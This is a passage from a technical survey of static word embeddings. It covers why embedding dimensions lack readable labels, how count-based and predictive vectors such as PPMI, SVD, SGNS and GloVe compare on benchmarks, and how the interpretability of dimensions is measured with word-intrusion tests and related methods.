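| crown (context) | 1 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| juice (context) | 0 | 1 | −0.71 | 0.71 |
| the (context) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The dot product of *king* and *crown* is still 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, and that of *king* and *juice* is still −0.5 + 0.5 = 0. *King* and *queen* still have a cosine of 1, and *king* and *apple* a cosine of 0. But the columns no longer stand for *crown* and *juice*. The first column contrasts the two contexts, and the second has the same value for all three words, so it doesn't distinguish *king* from *apple*. The rotation alone removed the labels, without any compression, since two dimensions were enough for an exact fit both before and after.

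Stretching an axis keeps its label but can change the cosines between words. Suppose *pomegranate* had the vector (1, 1) and *king* had (1, 0), giving them a cosine of 0.71. Doubling the first dimension of every word vector and halving it for every context vector leaves all the word-context dot products unchanged. But *pomegranate* becomes (2, 1) and *king* becomes (2, 0), so their cosine rises to 0.89. Carrington and colleagues show that cosines stay the same only under rotations, reflections and uniform rescaling. They warn that one embedding may beat another on word tasks partly because of an arbitrary choice among solutions that fit the corpus equally well.

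This freedom is large. With 300 dimensions, A has 90,000 entries, and the rotations alone have 44,850 independent angles.

The same freedom could restore some labels. *Posterior Sampling of Probabilistic Word Embeddings* removes the ambiguity by fixing the vectors of d contexts in advance. Fixing 300 context vectors as (1, 0, 0, …), (0, 1, 0, …) and so on would make each number in a word's vector that word's fitted association with one named context. A suitable A could convert an existing model to this form without changing the loss, if none of the 300 chosen vectors was a linear combination of the others. But A would rarely be a rotation, so the cosines between words would change. The labels would also cover only 300 of perhaps 190,000 contexts.

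### SVD has fixed axes and still mixes meanings

Free axes are only part of the problem, since SVD fixes its axes and its dimensions still aren't readable. Carrington and colleagues list conditions that make the solution unique: the columns of W must be at right angles to one another and have length one, and the columns of C must also be at right angles, run from longest to shortest, and have a positive first non-zero entry. SVD produces such columns, ordered by how much of the table each one accounts for. Unless two columns account for equal amounts, their order and direction are fixed, apart from sign.

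None of these conditions concerns meaning, so a column may still combine unrelated contexts. Fixed axes ensure that two people who compress the same table get the same columns, but they don't ensure that a column has a readable meaning.

### Does training favour some axes?

SGNS and GloVe begin with random numbers, and those numbers largely determine where the axes end up. Word2vec uses gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the numbers in the direction that improves the fit fastest. Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, analyses models that multiply two learned tables, as SGNS does with W and C. Rotating both tables at the start rotates every later step of gradient descent by the same amount. The rotated and unrotated runs have exactly the same dot products throughout, but different numbers in each dimension.

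The exact position of a meaning relative to the axes therefore depends on the random starting numbers, and there is no reason for dimension 17 in one run to resemble dimension 17 in another. If the starting numbers are drawn from a bell curve, the vectors are equally likely to point in any direction. If they are drawn from a fixed range, such as −1 to 1, the vectors fill a cube and are slightly more likely to point toward its corners.

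Some other training methods depend on the choice of axes. Adam, a popular alternative to plain gradient descent, adjusts the step size separately for each coordinate, using the squares of its past gradients. The order of squaring and rotating matters. Squaring the entries of (1, 0) and then rotating it by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71), but rotating first and then squaring gives (0.5, 0.5). Singh shows that under Adam, two runs whose starting points differ only by a rotation can differ by more than a rotation after the first step.

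This matters for GloVe because Pennington and colleagues trained it with AdaGrad, which also scales each coordinate separately. DePavia, Charisopoulos and Willett (2025) group AdaGrad with Adam as an adaptive method in *How do simple rotations affect the implicit bias of Adam?*, although their result about rotations concerns Adam. Singh's main comparison of nine methods does not include AdaGrad, but the argument about squaring also applies to it.

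There is some evidence of special axes in larger models. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, examined a language model with 200 million parameters whose internal vectors had 1,280 coordinates. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 coordinates took extreme values, although in theory the axes should have been arbitrary. After a random rotation, the values spread out as theory predicts for arbitrary axes. The researchers ruled out several explanations and provisionally attributed the extreme values to the Adam optimizer.

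GloVe is a much simpler model, so its axes may behave differently. Even if AdaGrad does favour certain axes, that wouldn't make them readable, because a coordinate can have extreme values without its top words sharing any meaning.

### Readable directions that are not dimensions

Meaning can still lie along directions that cut across the stored dimensions. Karkada and colleagues looked for these by replacing the SGNS loss with a simpler approximation that they could solve with algebra. In its basic form, their model fits this table:

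M(w, c) = [P(w, c) − P(w)P(c)] / ½[P(w, c) + P(w)P(c)]

For *king* and *crown* this is 0.67, close to the PMI of 0.69. For *king* and *juice* it is −2 instead of the PMI of minus infinity, so the table has no infinite values to distort the fit.

The best d-dimensional solution consists of the d strongest eigenvectors of M, scaled by their importance. Each eigenvector is a pattern of weights across the vocabulary, and the strongest ones account for the most structure in the table. If the starting numbers are very small, training learns these patterns one at a time, strongest first. The algebra determines the patterns but allows any rotation of them. In the simplest case that Karkada and colleagues solve, training leaves the orientation exactly as it was at the start.

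To check whether real word2vec vectors behaved similarly, they trained 200-dimensional vectors for 10,000 words on two billion words of Wikipedia. They then calculated the principal components, the directions along which the vectors vary most, and listed the words closest to each:

| Principal component of word2vec | Closest words include |
|---|---|
| 1 | jones, scott, gary, frank |
| 2 | government, council, national, established |
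| 3 | adjacent, located, built, surface |
| 11 | combat, enemy, offensive, deployed |
| 13 | britain, produced, anglo, ltd |
| 100 | il, northern, di, worker |

Karkada and colleagues describe the first three components as biography, government and geography, and these labels seem fair. Component 11 is clearly about war, component 13 mixes Britain with business, and component 100 has no obvious theme. The lists suggest that readability declines from the strongest components to the weakest. But they cover only a few selected components, and no independent judges tried to name the themes, so they don't show how many of the 200 components are readable.

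The "government" component, component 2, is a weighted sum of all 200 columns in the vector file, so a reader has to calculate it rather than look it up in column 2. Several methods go beyond principal components and search for a rotation with more readable axes.

Compressing counts gives similar results. When Karkada and colleagues applied SVD to a PPMI matrix, the strongest components included ones for people's names and government, and the fourteenth was plainly about music (*piano*, *vocal*, *orchestra*). Component 100 started with *org*, *figure*, *standing* and *riding*, which have no obvious common theme. SVD's columns already follow the strongest directions, so a reader can inspect them without first undoing an arbitrary rotation.

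### What a reader can still recover

Some explanations don't depend on the axes at all. Suppose a linear classifier, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, has to decide whether a text is about royalty. Its input is the average of the text's word vectors. For a text of n words, with classifier weights θ and a constant b, the score is:

score = b + θ · (w₁ + … + wₙ) / n = b + (θ · w₁) / n + … + (θ · wₙ) / n

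The score splits exactly into one contribution per word. With θ = (2, −1) and b = 0, the two-word text *king apple* scores 0.5, with *king* contributing 1 and *apple* −0.5. The 45-degree rotation changes θ to (2.12, 0.71) but leaves both contributions the same. A person can therefore see which words raised or lowered the score without knowing what any dimension means.

This is close to reading a bag-of-words classifier, which learns a list of weights that a person can read, one for each word in the vocabulary. *King* might have a weight of 2 and *apple* −1. The embedding classifier doesn't learn such a list, but calculating θ · w for every word produces one.

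Word weights can vary more freely in a bag-of-words classifier than in an embedding classifier. A bag-of-words classifier can give *smart* and *dumb* opposite weights if its training examples support this. An embedding classifier gives each word the weight θ · w, so words with similar vectors tend to get similar weights. In the word2vec model that Lenci examined, *dumb* was the nearest neighbour of *smart*, so the two would tend to get similar weights. But an embedding classifier can also give a sensible weight to a word that never appeared in its training examples, if the word's vector resembles those of words that did.

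Splitting the score by word shows how much each word counts for or against a label, but not why. With explicit vectors, a reader could also divide each word's contribution among named contexts. Before the rotation, θ · w for *king* is 2, all from *crown* and none from *juice*. After the rotation, the same total is 1.5 from the first dimension and 0.5 from the second, and a different rotation would divide it differently. The split by word also works only if the classifier is linear. If a neural network combines the averaged numbers non-linearly, the effect of one word depends on the others in the text.

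A reader can also recover some named associations if the context vectors are still available. Levy and Goldberg note that most applications keep W and discard C. With both, the dot product of the word vector for *king* and the context vector for *crown* estimates their PMI minus log k, and repeating this for every context produces an approximate explicit row for *king*. Rotating W and C together doesn't change the result. Because the row is reconstructed from compressed vectors, a high value doesn't prove that the two words ever occurred together in the corpus.

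### Is prediction to blame?

The SGNS objective allows vectors in which every dimension is labelled. If d equalled the number of contexts, each context could have a vector with a 1 in its own position and zeros everywhere else. The dot product w · c would then be a single entry in the word's vector, and the best value for that entry would be PMI(w, c) − log k. The result would be an explicit PMI matrix shifted by a constant, except that pairs that never occur would need a large negative number in place of minus infinity. This matrix would score better on the objective than any 300-dimensional embedding, although a rotated version without labels would score equally well.

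A method can lose the labels on its dimensions without using prediction, as SVD shows. Carrington and colleagues write LSA as a search for any two small tables whose product comes closest to the original table, and in that form it allows the same changes of axes as word2vec. SVD picks out one solution by adding conditions that the search doesn't require.

The linear analogies that made word2vec famous also seem to come largely from the co-occurrence counts. In *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025) report that the pattern linking *king*, *man*, *woman* and *queen* already appears in the top eigenvectors of a table of P(w, c) / [P(w)P(c)], the ratio inside PMI. The pattern persists even when researchers remove from the corpus every word pair that illustrates the relation.

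The labels therefore disappear for two reasons other than prediction itself. A few hundred dimensions have to represent a much larger number of contexts, and an objective based only on dot products does not favor aligning those dimensions with anything a person could name.

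## Do predictive embeddings perform better than count-based vectors?

SGNS and PPMI use almost the same information, so it isn't obvious that one should capture meaning better than the other. When word2vec became popular, many researchers assumed it was better, although almost nobody had compared the two kinds of vector properly. Baroni, Dinu and Kruszewski reported the first systematic comparison in *Don't count, predict!* (2014). They had long worked with count-based vectors and admitted that they had secretly hoped to find that word2vec was all hype.

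### A clear win for word2vec

Baroni and colleagues compiled a corpus of about 2.8 billion words from web pages, Wikipedia and the British National Corpus, and made vectors for its 300,000 most common words. Their 36 count-based models differed in window size, in how they reweighted the counts, and in whether and how they compressed them. Their 48 predictive models all used CBOW (continuous bag of words), the other word2vec training method, which trains a model to predict a word from the sum of its neighbours' vectors.

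The 14 test measures covered similarity ratings, synonym questions, sorting nouns into categories, judging which nouns typically go with a verb, and analogies. These are some of the scores for the one model of each kind that did best overall, on a scale where 100 is perfect:

| Test | Count-based | Predictive |
|---|---|---|
| WordSim-353 (rated word pairs) | 62 | 73 |
| MEN (rated word pairs) | 72 | 80 |
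| TOEFL (synonym questions) | 76 | 86 |
| Sorting 402 nouns into 21 categories | 64 | 71 |
| Sorting 44 nouns into 6 categories | 84 | 77 |
| Analogies | 43 | 67 |

The predictive model scored higher on 11 of the 14 measures, although some of them overlap. The analogy test, for example, counts once as a whole and once for each half. Poor settings also hurt predictive models less. The worst predictive model overall scored 60 on WordSim-353, compared with 16 for the worst count-based model.

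Baroni and colleagues ranked all 84 models on each test. The best count-based model was explicit, with 300,000 labelled dimensions, and its average rank was 35th. The best SVD model averaged 42nd, and the best predictive model, with 400 dimensions, averaged 10th. In these results, compressing the counts removed the labels without improving performance, and only switching to word2vec improved it.

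### How the arithmetic affects analogy scores

The gap was widest on analogies. In the experiments that produced the explicit row for *king*, Levy and Goldberg also found that the method used to solve analogies can account for most of such a gap.

If all vectors have length one, adding and subtracting them amounts to adding and subtracting cosines. For the puzzle "*London* is to *England* as *Baghdad* is to what?", the usual method picks the word x with the highest value of:

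cos(x, England) − cos(x, London) + cos(x, Baghdad)

The answer should resemble *England* because both are countries, and *Baghdad* because both are in the same part of the world. But in the explicit vectors, the cosines with *Baghdad* are so much larger than the others that they decide the result. Levy and Goldberg proposed multiplying and dividing instead:

cos(x, England) × cos(x, Baghdad) / [cos(x, London) + 0.001]

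The 0.001 prevents division by zero. The two methods give different answers:

| Candidate | Cosine with England | Cosine with London | Cosine with Baghdad | Adding | Multiplying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosul | 0.031 | 0.031 | 0.244 | 0.244 | 0.236 |
| Iraq | 0.049 | 0.038 | 0.206 | 0.217 | 0.259 |

Adding the cosines gives *Mosul*, another Iraqi city. Multiplying them gives *Iraq*, because multiplication compares the cosines by ratio. The cosine with *England* is 58% higher for *Iraq* than for *Mosul*, which more than makes up for the disadvantage of *Iraq* on the other two cosines.

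Levy and Goldberg tried both methods on two sets of puzzles. About half of the Google set concerns meaning, such as countries and their capitals, and the rest concerns grammar. The MSR set is all grammar, with puzzles such as "*good* is to *best* as *smart* is to what?" The percentages of correct answers were:

| | Explicit, adding | word2vec, adding | Explicit, multiplying | word2vec, multiplying |
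|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 45.1 | 62.7 | 68.2 | 66.7 |
| MSR | 29.0 | 54.0 | 56.8 | 59.1 |

Multiplying improved results for both kinds of vector, but much more for explicit vectors, which then scored slightly higher than word2vec on the Google set. Levy and Goldberg concluded that word2vec preserves patterns already in the co-occurrence counts rather than finding new ones.

The two kinds of vector had different strengths. When similarity scores were multiplied, explicit vectors solved 92.7% of the puzzles about world capitals, compared with 77.6% for word2vec. On past tenses, word2vec solved 65.8%, compared with 48.9% for explicit vectors. The explicit vectors produced *who* as a wrong answer to 138 of the past-tense puzzles, probably because such a common word shares some contexts with almost every verb.

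However, the near-tie on the MSR set overstates how well the explicit vectors compare with word2vec. Levy and colleagues later pointed out that the explicit vectors' contexts recorded the position of each neighbouring word, while word2vec's recorded only the words themselves. This gave the explicit vectors an advantage, because word order carries a lot of information about grammar.

### PPMI with a shift

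In their other 2014 comparison, Levy and Goldberg gave both methods plain contexts without positions. They also changed PPMI to match what SGNS fits, which is PMI minus log k, where k is the number of negative samples:

SPPMI(w, c) = max(PMI(w, c) − log k, 0)

With k = 5, this shifted PPMI gives a context a positive value only if it occurs with the word more than five times as often as chance predicts. The dimensions keep their labels, and each row has fewer nonzero entries, which should make it easier to read.

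Levy and Goldberg tried three values of k for each method, and used 1,000 dimensions for SVD and SGNS. With the best k for each test, the scores were:

| | Shifted PPMI | SVD | SGNS |
|---|---|---|---|
| WordSim-353 | 0.687 | 0.691 | 0.666 |
| MEN | 0.721 | 0.735 | 0.716 |
| Google analogies | 0.655 | 0.567 | 0.619 |
| MSR (grammatical) analogies | 0.466 | 0.448 | 0.627 |

Levy and Goldberg regard the methods as about equal on the two similarity tests, where the differences are small. SGNS does much better on grammatical analogies. They suggest that these analogies depend on very common words, such as *the*, *will* and *had*. SGNS gives frequent pairs more weight, while SVD weights every cell of the table equally and PPMI gives rare words too much weight. PPMI also discards negative associations, which can matter for grammar. For example, all verbs have a strong negative association with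 a preceding *the* or *each*.

### Giving both kinds the same settings

Levy and Goldberg's results are hard to reconcile with the large advantage that Baroni and colleagues had reported for predictive embeddings. With Ido Dagan, they examined whether hyperparameters, the settings a researcher chooses before training, explained the difference. Word2vec includes several useful settings by default, and researchers can apply most of them to count-based vectors too.

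The shift by log k is one example. Another is context-distribution smoothing. When word2vec draws its negative samples, it does not draw contexts strictly in proportion to their frequency, but raises each count to the power of 0.75 first. The same change works in PMI, where it replaces P(c) with:

P′(c) = count(c)^0.75 / Σ count(c′)^0.75

Suppose one context occurs 10,000 times and another 16 times, so the first is 625 times as common. Smoothing reduces the counts to 1,000 and 8, making the first only 125 times as common. PMI divides by the probability of the context, so the rare context's PMI falls by log₂ 5, or about 2.3, relative to the common one's. This counteracts PPMI's bias toward rare words and should also help a reader, since it moves obscure names down the row and ordinary words up.

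Levy and colleagues argue that the earlier comparison was uneven because Baroni and colleagues used word2vec's recommended settings, which include negative sampling and smoothing, but left both the shift and the smoothing out of their count-based models. They also think SVD was handicapped by the textbook method, which multiplies each of SVD's new columns by a number that reflects the column's importance. With a window of two words, this lowered SVD's average score on similarity tests from 0.612 to 0.551. The finding that explicit vectors beat SVD may therefore be partly due to a poor choice of SVD vectors.

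To compare the methods fairly, they trained 672 sets of vectors on the same 1.5 billion words of Wikipedia: 72 with PPMI, 432 with SVD, 144 with SGNS and 24 with GloVe. They chose the settings for each method on one half of a test and scored it on the other half, then swapped the halves and averaged the results. With a window of two words and the multiplying method for analogies, the scores were:

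| Test | PPMI | SVD | SGNS | GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WordSim-353, similar pairs | 0.732 | 0.772 | 0.789 | 0.720 |
| WordSim-353, related pairs | 0.699 | 0.671 | 0.675 | 0.605 |
| MEN | 0.744 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.728 |
| Mechanical Turk | 0.654 | 0.647 | 0.661 | 0.606 |
| Rare Words | 0.457 | 0.508 | 0.449 | 0.389 |
| SimLex-999 | 0.382 | 0.425 | 0.433 | 0.388 |
| Google analogies | 0.677 | 0.591 | 0.689 | 0.666 |
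| MSR analogies | 0.535 | 0.468 | 0.644 | 0.591 |

Averaged over the similarity tests in the first six rows, PPMI scores 0.611, SGNS 0.630 and SVD 0.633. PPMI beats SGNS on related pairs and rare words, but loses by five or six points (0.05 or 0.06) on similar pairs and SimLex-999. On Google analogies, PPMI is 1.2 points behind SGNS in this table, or 3.7 if each method uses its best window. SGNS has a big lead only on MSR's grammatical analogies, where it is 11 points ahead. Levy and colleagues conclude that neither approach has a consistent advantage.

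GloVe scores lower than SGNS in every row, so results vary within the "predictive" group too. *SimLex-999* (2014), which introduced the benchmark of that name, also reports a comparison on a smaller corpus, in which neural models had no clear advantage over count-based ones on WordSim-353 and MEN taken together.

These results change the apparent benefit of giving up labels. Keeping all the labels lowers scores on similarity tasks by about two points on average, but lowers scores on grammar tasks much more. Recording word positions, as in Levy and Goldberg's earlier experiment, may recover some of the loss on grammar, and it also adds information to the labels.

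### More text helps prediction more

Most of these comparisons used more than a billion words. Sahlgren and Lenci (2016), in *The Effects of Data Size and Frequency Range on Distributional Semantic Models*, trained several methods on the first 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words of a web corpus. They tested each one on two sets of synonym questions and three sets of rated pairs. These are the averages over the five tests, again with 100 as perfect:

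| Words of text | PPMI | SVD without its top 200 dimensions | SGNS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 14.3 | 15.2 | 8.1 |
| 10 million | 32.2 | 34.7 | 28.6 |
| 100 million | 43.2 | 49.8 | 45.7 |
| 1 billion | 47.6 | 54.1 | 55.1 |

PPMI was ahead of SGNS on the two smaller corpora and behind on the two larger ones. At a million words, every method did badly, and SGNS scored below chance on both sets of synonym questions. At a billion words, SGNS led PPMI by 7.5 points, far more than the gap Levy and colleagues had found on similarity tests. Most of that lead came from MEN and one small set of synonym questions. Sahlgren and Lenci also smoothed the contexts for PPMI but saw no consistent improvement, so the benefit Levy and colleagues reported may depend on the corpus or on other settings.

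The unusual SVD variant in the table removes the 200 strongest dimensions and keeps the next 2,800. On a billion-word corpus, it almost matched SGNS without any prediction, but its dimensions have no labels.

Rare words are a partial exception to the advantage of SGNS on large corpora. For test items whose words occurred at most 728 times in the billion-word corpus, CBOW scored highest at 27.1, followed by PPMI at 25.8 and SGNS at 18.8.

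In a small recent comparison, the methods performed about equally well. Loganathan, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse PPMI Graph Averaging for Random Indexing Embeddings*, trained 200-dimensional vectors on 1.4 million words of fairy tales. On WordSim-353, PPMI compressed with SVD scored 0.439, CBOW 0.405 and skip-gram 0.400. On SimLex-999, CBOW scored 0.241, skip-gram 0.215 and SVD 0.195. Word2vec went through the text 50 times, which may explain why it performed better on so little text than in Sahlgren and Lenci's experiment. Each score comes from a single training run. All three methods produce unlabelled dimensions, so the comparison is evidence about the effect of prediction but not about the value of labels.

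### What explicit vectors cost to store and use

Dense vectors have a more dependable advantage in size. The explicit vectors that Levy and Goldberg built average 1,595 non-zero entries per word, or about 302 million in all. If each entry needs four bytes for its value and four for its column number, they take up about 2.4 gigabytes. The word2vec vectors for the same vocabulary have 600 numbers per word and don't need column numbers, so they take up about 0.45 gigabytes.

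The difference matters more when another program uses the vectors. Each unit in a neural network's first layer needs a weight for every input dimension. With 100 units, 500-dimensional vectors require 50,000 weights. Explicit vectors with 189,533 dimensions require about 19 million, which take longer to train and need more examples to set well.

Count-based vectors can also be difficult to build from a large corpus. The number of cells in a word-by-word table grows with the square of the vocabulary, although most of the cells are empty. The table Sahlgren and Lenci built from a billion-word corpus had more than 4 million rows and as many columns, and they had to cut it to 50,000 columns to make SVD feasible. On a corpus of 10.5 billion words, with a vocabulary of about 620,000, Levy and colleagues could test only SGNS and GloVe because the count-based methods used too much memory to be practical.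 SGNS took about half a day for each combination of settings, and GloVe took several days.

Levy and Goldberg expected SVD to have an advantage on large corpora because it works from a table of total counts, while SGNS processes each occurrence of a word-context pair separately. But SGNS doesn't have to hold that table in memory, which mattered more on the larger corpus.

SGNS also scored higher on some tests because it could train on more text. On MSR analogies, it reached 0.729 with the large corpus, compared with at most 0.645 on Wikipedia alone, and on Google analogies its score rose from 0.714 to 0.758. On three of the six similarity tests, however, trying more settings on the smaller corpus helped more than adding text.

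### Beyond tests on single words

None of these tests is a downstream task, and good similarity scores are an unreliable guide to how well vectors will do in one. Carlson, Bauer and Manning (2025), in *A New Pair of GloVes*, trained new GloVe vectors on recent text and compared them with the 2014 originals. One new set came from Dolma, a large collection of web pages, books and social media posts. The researchers also tested the vectors on named-entity recognition, the task of finding the names of people, places and organisations in a text:

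| 300-dimensional GloVe vectors | SimLex-999 | MEN | Names in 2023 world news |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014, Wikipedia and newswire | 0.371 | 0.737 | 84.5 |
| 2024, Wikipedia and newswire | 0.338 | 0.690 | 84.9 |
| 2024, Dolma | 0.270 | 0.651 | 86.2 |

The three sets rank in the opposite order on the similarity tests from their order on the news task. The newer vectors cover words such as *covid* that did not have their current use in 2014 and are not in the old similarity tests. Ranking count-based and predictive vectors on these tests could therefore mislead someone choosing vectors for an application.

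When researchers tune both predictive embeddings and explicit vectors and use them as input to classifiers, the embeddings tend to have a clearer lead than they do on similarity ratings. The average two-point gap on similarity tests therefore probably underestimates how much performance a working system loses by keeping labelled dimensions.

Few new systems require a direct choice between predictive and count-based vectors, because language models now dominate the field. These models give a word a different vector in each sentence, unlike static embeddings such as word2vec and GloVe. Xue, Wei and colleagues (2026) note in *What Does Each Part of Speech Need?* that static embeddings remain in use where models must be small and fast. Even dense tables can be inconveniently large for such models. Xue and colleagues' table, which has separate vectors for a word's uses as a noun, verb and so on,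 has 2.06 million rows of 300 numbers and takes up 2,468 megabytes. *A Comparative Analysis of Static Word Embeddings for Hungarian* (2025) gives low computing requirements as a reason to keep using static vectors for that language.

Static vectors are also research tools. *Semantic burstiness across principal directions of textual variation* (2026) uses GloVe to study how meaning varies over the course of a text, partly because shuffling the words changes the order of the GloVe vectors but not the vectors themselves. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) uses GloVe, word2vec and fastText (a later relative of word2vec) as a baseline for work on what language models represent. If a simple program can recover a fact about a place from static vectors, recovering the same fact from a language model is weaker evidence that the model has learned anything beyond which words occur together.

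## How is the interpretability of a dimension measured?

Similarity and analogy scores don't depend on what any one dimension means, so researchers have to measure the interpretability of dimensions separately. One way is to look at a dimension's top words and judge whether they belong together, but people who choose their own examples tend to choose good ones. The word intrusion test instead gives judges a question with a correct answer.

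### Spotting the intruder

Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues devised the test for topic models in *Reading Tea Leaves* (2009). A topic model gives each word a probability in each topic and describes every document as a mixture of topics. The researchers took a topic's five most probable words and added an intruder, a word with a low probability in that topic but a high probability in another. The low probability makes the intruder unlikely to fit in by accident, and the high probability in another topic stops judges from spotting it merely because it is rare.

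Judges then saw the six words in random order and picked the one that didn't belong. In *dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow*, most people pick *apple*. In *car, teacher, platypus, agile, blue, Zaire*, the words have no clear connection, so judges have to guess, with a one in six chance of being right.

Eight people, recruited through a website that offers small paid jobs, judged each topic. The topic's score, which Chang and colleagues call model precision, is the share of judges who chose the planted intruder. One low-scoring topic from newspaper articles included the words *committee*, *legislation*, *proposal*, *republican* and *taxis*. Seven of the eight judges chose *taxis*, which was one of the topic's own words, so at most one judge found the real intruder. The topic therefore scores no better than one with no theme, although a reader would probably call it "politics" and ignore the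 stray word.

The study also showed that readability must be tested separately from prediction. Chang and colleagues compared three kinds of topic model, and the one that was generally best at predicting the words of unseen documents did worst with the human judges.

Researchers later adapted the test to word vectors. Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2015), in *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations*, ranked the whole vocabulary by its values on one dimension and took the top four words. They added an intruder from the bottom half of the ranking that was in the top 10% on some other dimension. One of their items was:

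*naval, industrial, technological, marine, identity*

The intruder among *naval*, *industrial*, *technological*, *marine* and *identity* is *identity*, which a judge guessing at random would pick 20% of the time. It is hard to name one meaning that covers the other four, because *naval* and *marine* are about the sea while *industrial* and *technological* are about industry. But all four can be adjectives and *identity* can't, so a judge could find the intruder from grammar alone. Chang and colleagues told their judges to go by meaning and ignore grammar. Even with that instruction, a right answer shows only that the judge saw some difference, not that they could name what the dimension stands for.

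### How far judges agree

Faruqui and colleagues gave three judges 100 items from dense vectors, including GloVe and skip-gram, and 100 from sparse versions of the same vectors. On average, the judges found 57% of the intruders in the dense vectors and 71% in the sparse ones. Some of these answers were lucky guesses. If a judge recognises the intruder in a share s of the items and guesses evenly in the rest, then:

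accuracy = s + (1 − s) / 5

An accuracy of 57% then means that the judge recognised the intruder in about 46% of the items, and 71% means about 64%.

The judges agreed with one another 70% of the time on the dense vectors and 77% on the sparse ones. Fleiss' kappa, a statistic that corrects for chance agreement, was 0.40 and 0.45:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

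These figures make sense if two judges count as agreeing whenever both are right or both are wrong, even if they chose different wrong words. Two judges who are each right 57% of the time would then agree by chance in 0.57² + 0.43², or 51%, of cases. That gives a kappa of (0.70 − 0.51) / (1 − 0.51), or 0.39, close to the published value.

Musil and Mareček (2022), in *Exploring Interpretability of Independent Components of Word Embeddings*, recorded which word the judges agreed on. They trained 512-dimensional word2vec vectors, mostly on news, and made one item from the words with the highest values on each dimension and another from those with the lowest, for 1,024 in all. Three judges found 31% of the planted intruders on average. All three chose the intruder in 90 items and the same wrong word in 120. Random guessing would produce about 8 and 33 such items, respectively. So when the judges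 saw a clear pattern in an item, they more often excluded one of the dimension's own words than the intruder, as happened with *taxis*.

Both studies tested skip-gram vectors, so much of the gap between 57% and 31% probably comes from how the tests were designed. Faruqui and colleagues used only the 25 dimensions of each embedding whose values varied most. Musil and Mareček used every dimension in both directions, and they assume that usually at most one direction has a meaning. If judges found every intruder in half the items and guessed in the other half, they would score only 60%. For *SPINE* (2017), researchers sampled 300 of 1,000 dimensions at random, and when three judges chose three different words, the researchers picked one of the answers at random. Intrusion scores are therefore useful for comparing vectors within one study, but not across studies.

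### Distances in place of judges

Testing hundreds of dimensions with people is slow and expensive. Sun, Guo and colleagues (2016), in *Sparse Word Embeddings Using l1 Regularized Online Learning*, replaced the judges with a calculation. They built items in much the same way, with five top words and an intruder. One example is *poisson, parametric, markov, bayesian, stochastic, jodel*, where the first five words come from statistics and Jodel is an aircraft company. For each dimension they calculated:

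distance ratio = (average distance from the intruder to the top words) / (average distance between the top words)

They averaged this ratio over all dimensions and repeated the process ten times with different intruders. A ratio of 1 means the intruder is no farther from the top words than they are from one another. The dense vectors scored barely above 1, at 1.07 for GloVe, 1.09 for CBOW and 1.12 for skip-gram. Three kinds of sparse vector scored between 1.24 and 1.55.

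The distances come from the same embedding that the ratio is supposed to evaluate. Suppose two top words have the vectors (3, 0) and (3, 1), and the intruder has (0, 0). The top words are 1 apart, and the intruder is 3 and 3.16 away from them, so the ratio is 3.08. It would be the same whether the top words were *poisson* and *bayesian* or *poisson* and *wedding*. Şenel, Utlu and colleagues (2017) make this objection to a closely related measure in *Semantic Structure and Interpretability of Word Embeddings*. They point out that scores calculated directly from an embedding don't necessarily reflect how people would interpret it.

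The ratio also depends on the scale of each axis. Doubling the first number in every word vector raises the ratio from 3.08 to 6.04, although the words keep the same order on that dimension. As with *king* and *pomegranate*, the SGNS loss stays the same if the first number in every context vector is halved, so a dimension could score better without becoming any easier to interpret.

### Language models as judges

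A language model can take the test without using the embedding's own distances. Musil and Mareček gave GPT-3.5 five words at a time and asked which one didn't fit. They noticed that the model favoured words in certain positions, so they asked each question five times, moving the intruder to a different place each time, and counted the item as solved if at least three answers were right. They also tried GPT-4 on a limited number of examples. For comparison with word2vec, they tested axes found by independent component analysis (ICA), a method for choosing new axes in an existing embedding. The table shows how many of the 1,024 intruders each judge found:

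| Judge | word2vec dimensions | ICA axes |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 205 | 205 |
| People (average of three) | 317 | 426 |
| GPT-3.5 | 292 | 467 |
| GPT-4 | 273 | 524 |

The ICA axes were easier to read in tests with both people and models, but these results compare whole sets of axes and don't show that the same individual dimensions are readable to both. Musil and Mareček don't report item-by-item agreement, and the two tests used different items. People saw the top four words, while GPT-3.5 was given four words drawn from the top 20.

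Requiring three right answers out of five also lowers the chance level for the models. A model that guessed at random each time would solve about 6% of the items, or 59 of the 1,024, and one that always chose the same position would solve none. The table's baseline of 205 is therefore right for people but probably too high for the models. GPT-3.5 may have been further above chance on word2vec than the human judges, despite its lower score.

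A language model that scores higher than people on the test doesn't necessarily measure interpretability better, because the aim is to find out what a person can understand. For example, one of the ICA axes collected the surnames of famous people called David, and a model that knows all the names could solve an item like this more easily than most readers. Musil and Mareček consider the automated test a workable alternative to human judges, but say that researchers still need to find out which prompts and models make it reliable.

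Using several models is a sensible precaution. In *SCDTour*, Aida and Bollegala (2025) ran the test with versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen and averaged each model's accuracy over five runs. Results from all three supported the conclusion that axes reordered and merged by their method stayed about as readable as ICA axes. But when they asked the models whether words had changed meaning over time, Gemma and Qwen often just answered no, while Llama gave more balanced answers.

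### Scoring dimensions against a list of categories

Şenel and colleagues instead collected human judgements in advance about which words belong together. Their dataset, SEMCAT, has 6,559 words in 110 categories, such as *metals*, *cooking* and *geography*, with an average of 91 words each. They adapted it from online word lists made for teaching. A dimension scores high if nearly all its top words come from one category.

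For dimension i and category j, the score at the top end of the dimension is:

IS⁺(i, j) = 100 × |S_j ∩ V_i⁺(λ × n_j)| / n_j

S_j is the set of words in category j, and n_j is the number of words in it. V_i⁺(λ × n_j) is the set of λ × n_j words with the highest values on dimension i. With λ = 1, a category of 91 words can score 100 only if those words fill the top 91 places. With λ = 5, they can be anywhere in the top 455. A second score, IS⁻, does the same for the lowest values. The dimension's score is the highest of these scores over all categories and both ends, and the embedding's score is the average over its dimensions.

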